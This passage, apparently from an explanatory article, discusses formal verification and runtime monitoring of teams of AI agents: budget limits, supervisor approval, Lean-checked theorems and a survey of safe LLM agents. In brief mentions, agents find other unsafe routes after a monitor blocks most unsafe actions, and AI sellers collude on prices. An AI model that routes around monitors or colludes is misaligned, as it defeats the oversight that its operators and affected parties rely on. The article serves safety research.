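| The second agent spends 6 alone | 8 | 2 | Yes | No |
| The supervisor withdraws the permission | 8 | 2 | Yes | No |

Nothing malfunctioned. The limit of 10 is an invariant, but "the supervisor would approve the current total" is not, because an agent acting alone can make it false. Withdrawing the permission afterwards does not recover the 6 already spent. A manager who sees a signed total of 2 may also not realise that the team has spent 8.

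Proving that a team stays within a limit therefore doesn't prove that anyone approved what it did. This company could close the gap by lowering the shared limit to 5, and the second agent could then spend at most 3 alone. But that works only because the supervisor's rule is a number that software can check. If the supervisor is a person who judges whether each purchase is sensible, the agents can guarantee approval only by asking every time, so they can no longer act alone.

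Gopinath also uses Lean to check two examples that show the limits of the theorems. In the first, a component satisfies every condition but can never take a step, so a team can be proved safe and still be useless. Gopinath therefore asks for a second specification that lists what the team must be able to do. In the second, the supervisor's voting rule rejects every change to its own settings, including changes that withdraw a permission. A company that wants to be able to revoke permissions has to prove separately that its supervisor will allow it.

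### How much of this reaches today's agents

Few of these methods have been applied to agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents, and found no system with formal guarantees for whole tasks. The most mature approach, monitoring agents while they run, gave guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

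Blocking individual unsafe actions sometimes achieves little. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The evidence behind such figures is limited. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

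The survey is a weak guide to research on teams of agents, and a weaker one to research on collusion. Its scope includes studies of several agents, but none of its eight main search phrases mentions several agents or collusion, so the search could easily have missed relevant work. Its formal definition of the problem also concerns one agent with one plan.

Whether collusion defeats a proof depends on which property it proves. Two agents that conspire still cannot spend more than 10 if every payment goes through the orchestrator. But the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment broke no written rule, so there was no rule to prove they would follow. A rule against such collusion is hard to write because sellers in a competitive market also charge nearly identical prices, so a ban on matching prices would catch honest sellers. A ceiling just above the wholesale price would work only if the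 regulator knew that price.

### What engineers still have to supply

Every method here requires someone to write a specification for the group. Even the automatic search by Adalat and colleagues needs one before it can look for promises that imply it. Language models cannot yet write these specifications reliably. On one benchmark in the survey, only 25% to 34% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the specification is mistranslated, a proof can be valid but establish the wrong property.

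The engineer also needs a complete list of the participants, including every copy of the same system. In the logic that Abadi and Lamport use, combining two systems means joining their specifications with "and". Joining a specification to itself gives the same specification, which describes one system, so the engineer has to give each copy its own name. The proofs for any number of aircraft don't need a fixed list, but they apply only if every newcomer runs the same kind of controller.

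Gopinath's main theorem assumes that the team's membership is fixed. An extension, also checked in Lean, allows components to create new ones if each component and each parent-child pair meets certain conditions. The extension does not yet cover conditions on a whole set of children, such as a limit on their combined total. In its worked example, each new component inherits its parent's numerical limit, so two children could together reach twice that limit without breaking any condition in the proof.

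Finally, the engineer needs evidence that the running software matches the model. The simulated cars moved in one-second steps and always knew the gap ahead, but a real car has a noisy sensor and may be on a wet road. In a team of AI agents, the software must make the same payment that the orchestrator checked, and as with budget protocols, no agent may be able to bypass the check. Gopinath proposes a network of Lean checkers, one for each component, but has not built it. The next step Gopinath names is to build a prototype and prove that it matches the model.

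Monitors can test some of the assumptions during operation. But an assumption that held when checked may fail before the next action ends, and missing data doesn't show that the assumptions hold. Gopinath adds that a backup must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggered it. For example, if a robotaxi's backup is to ask remote staff for help, it has no backup once the staff stop answering in time.
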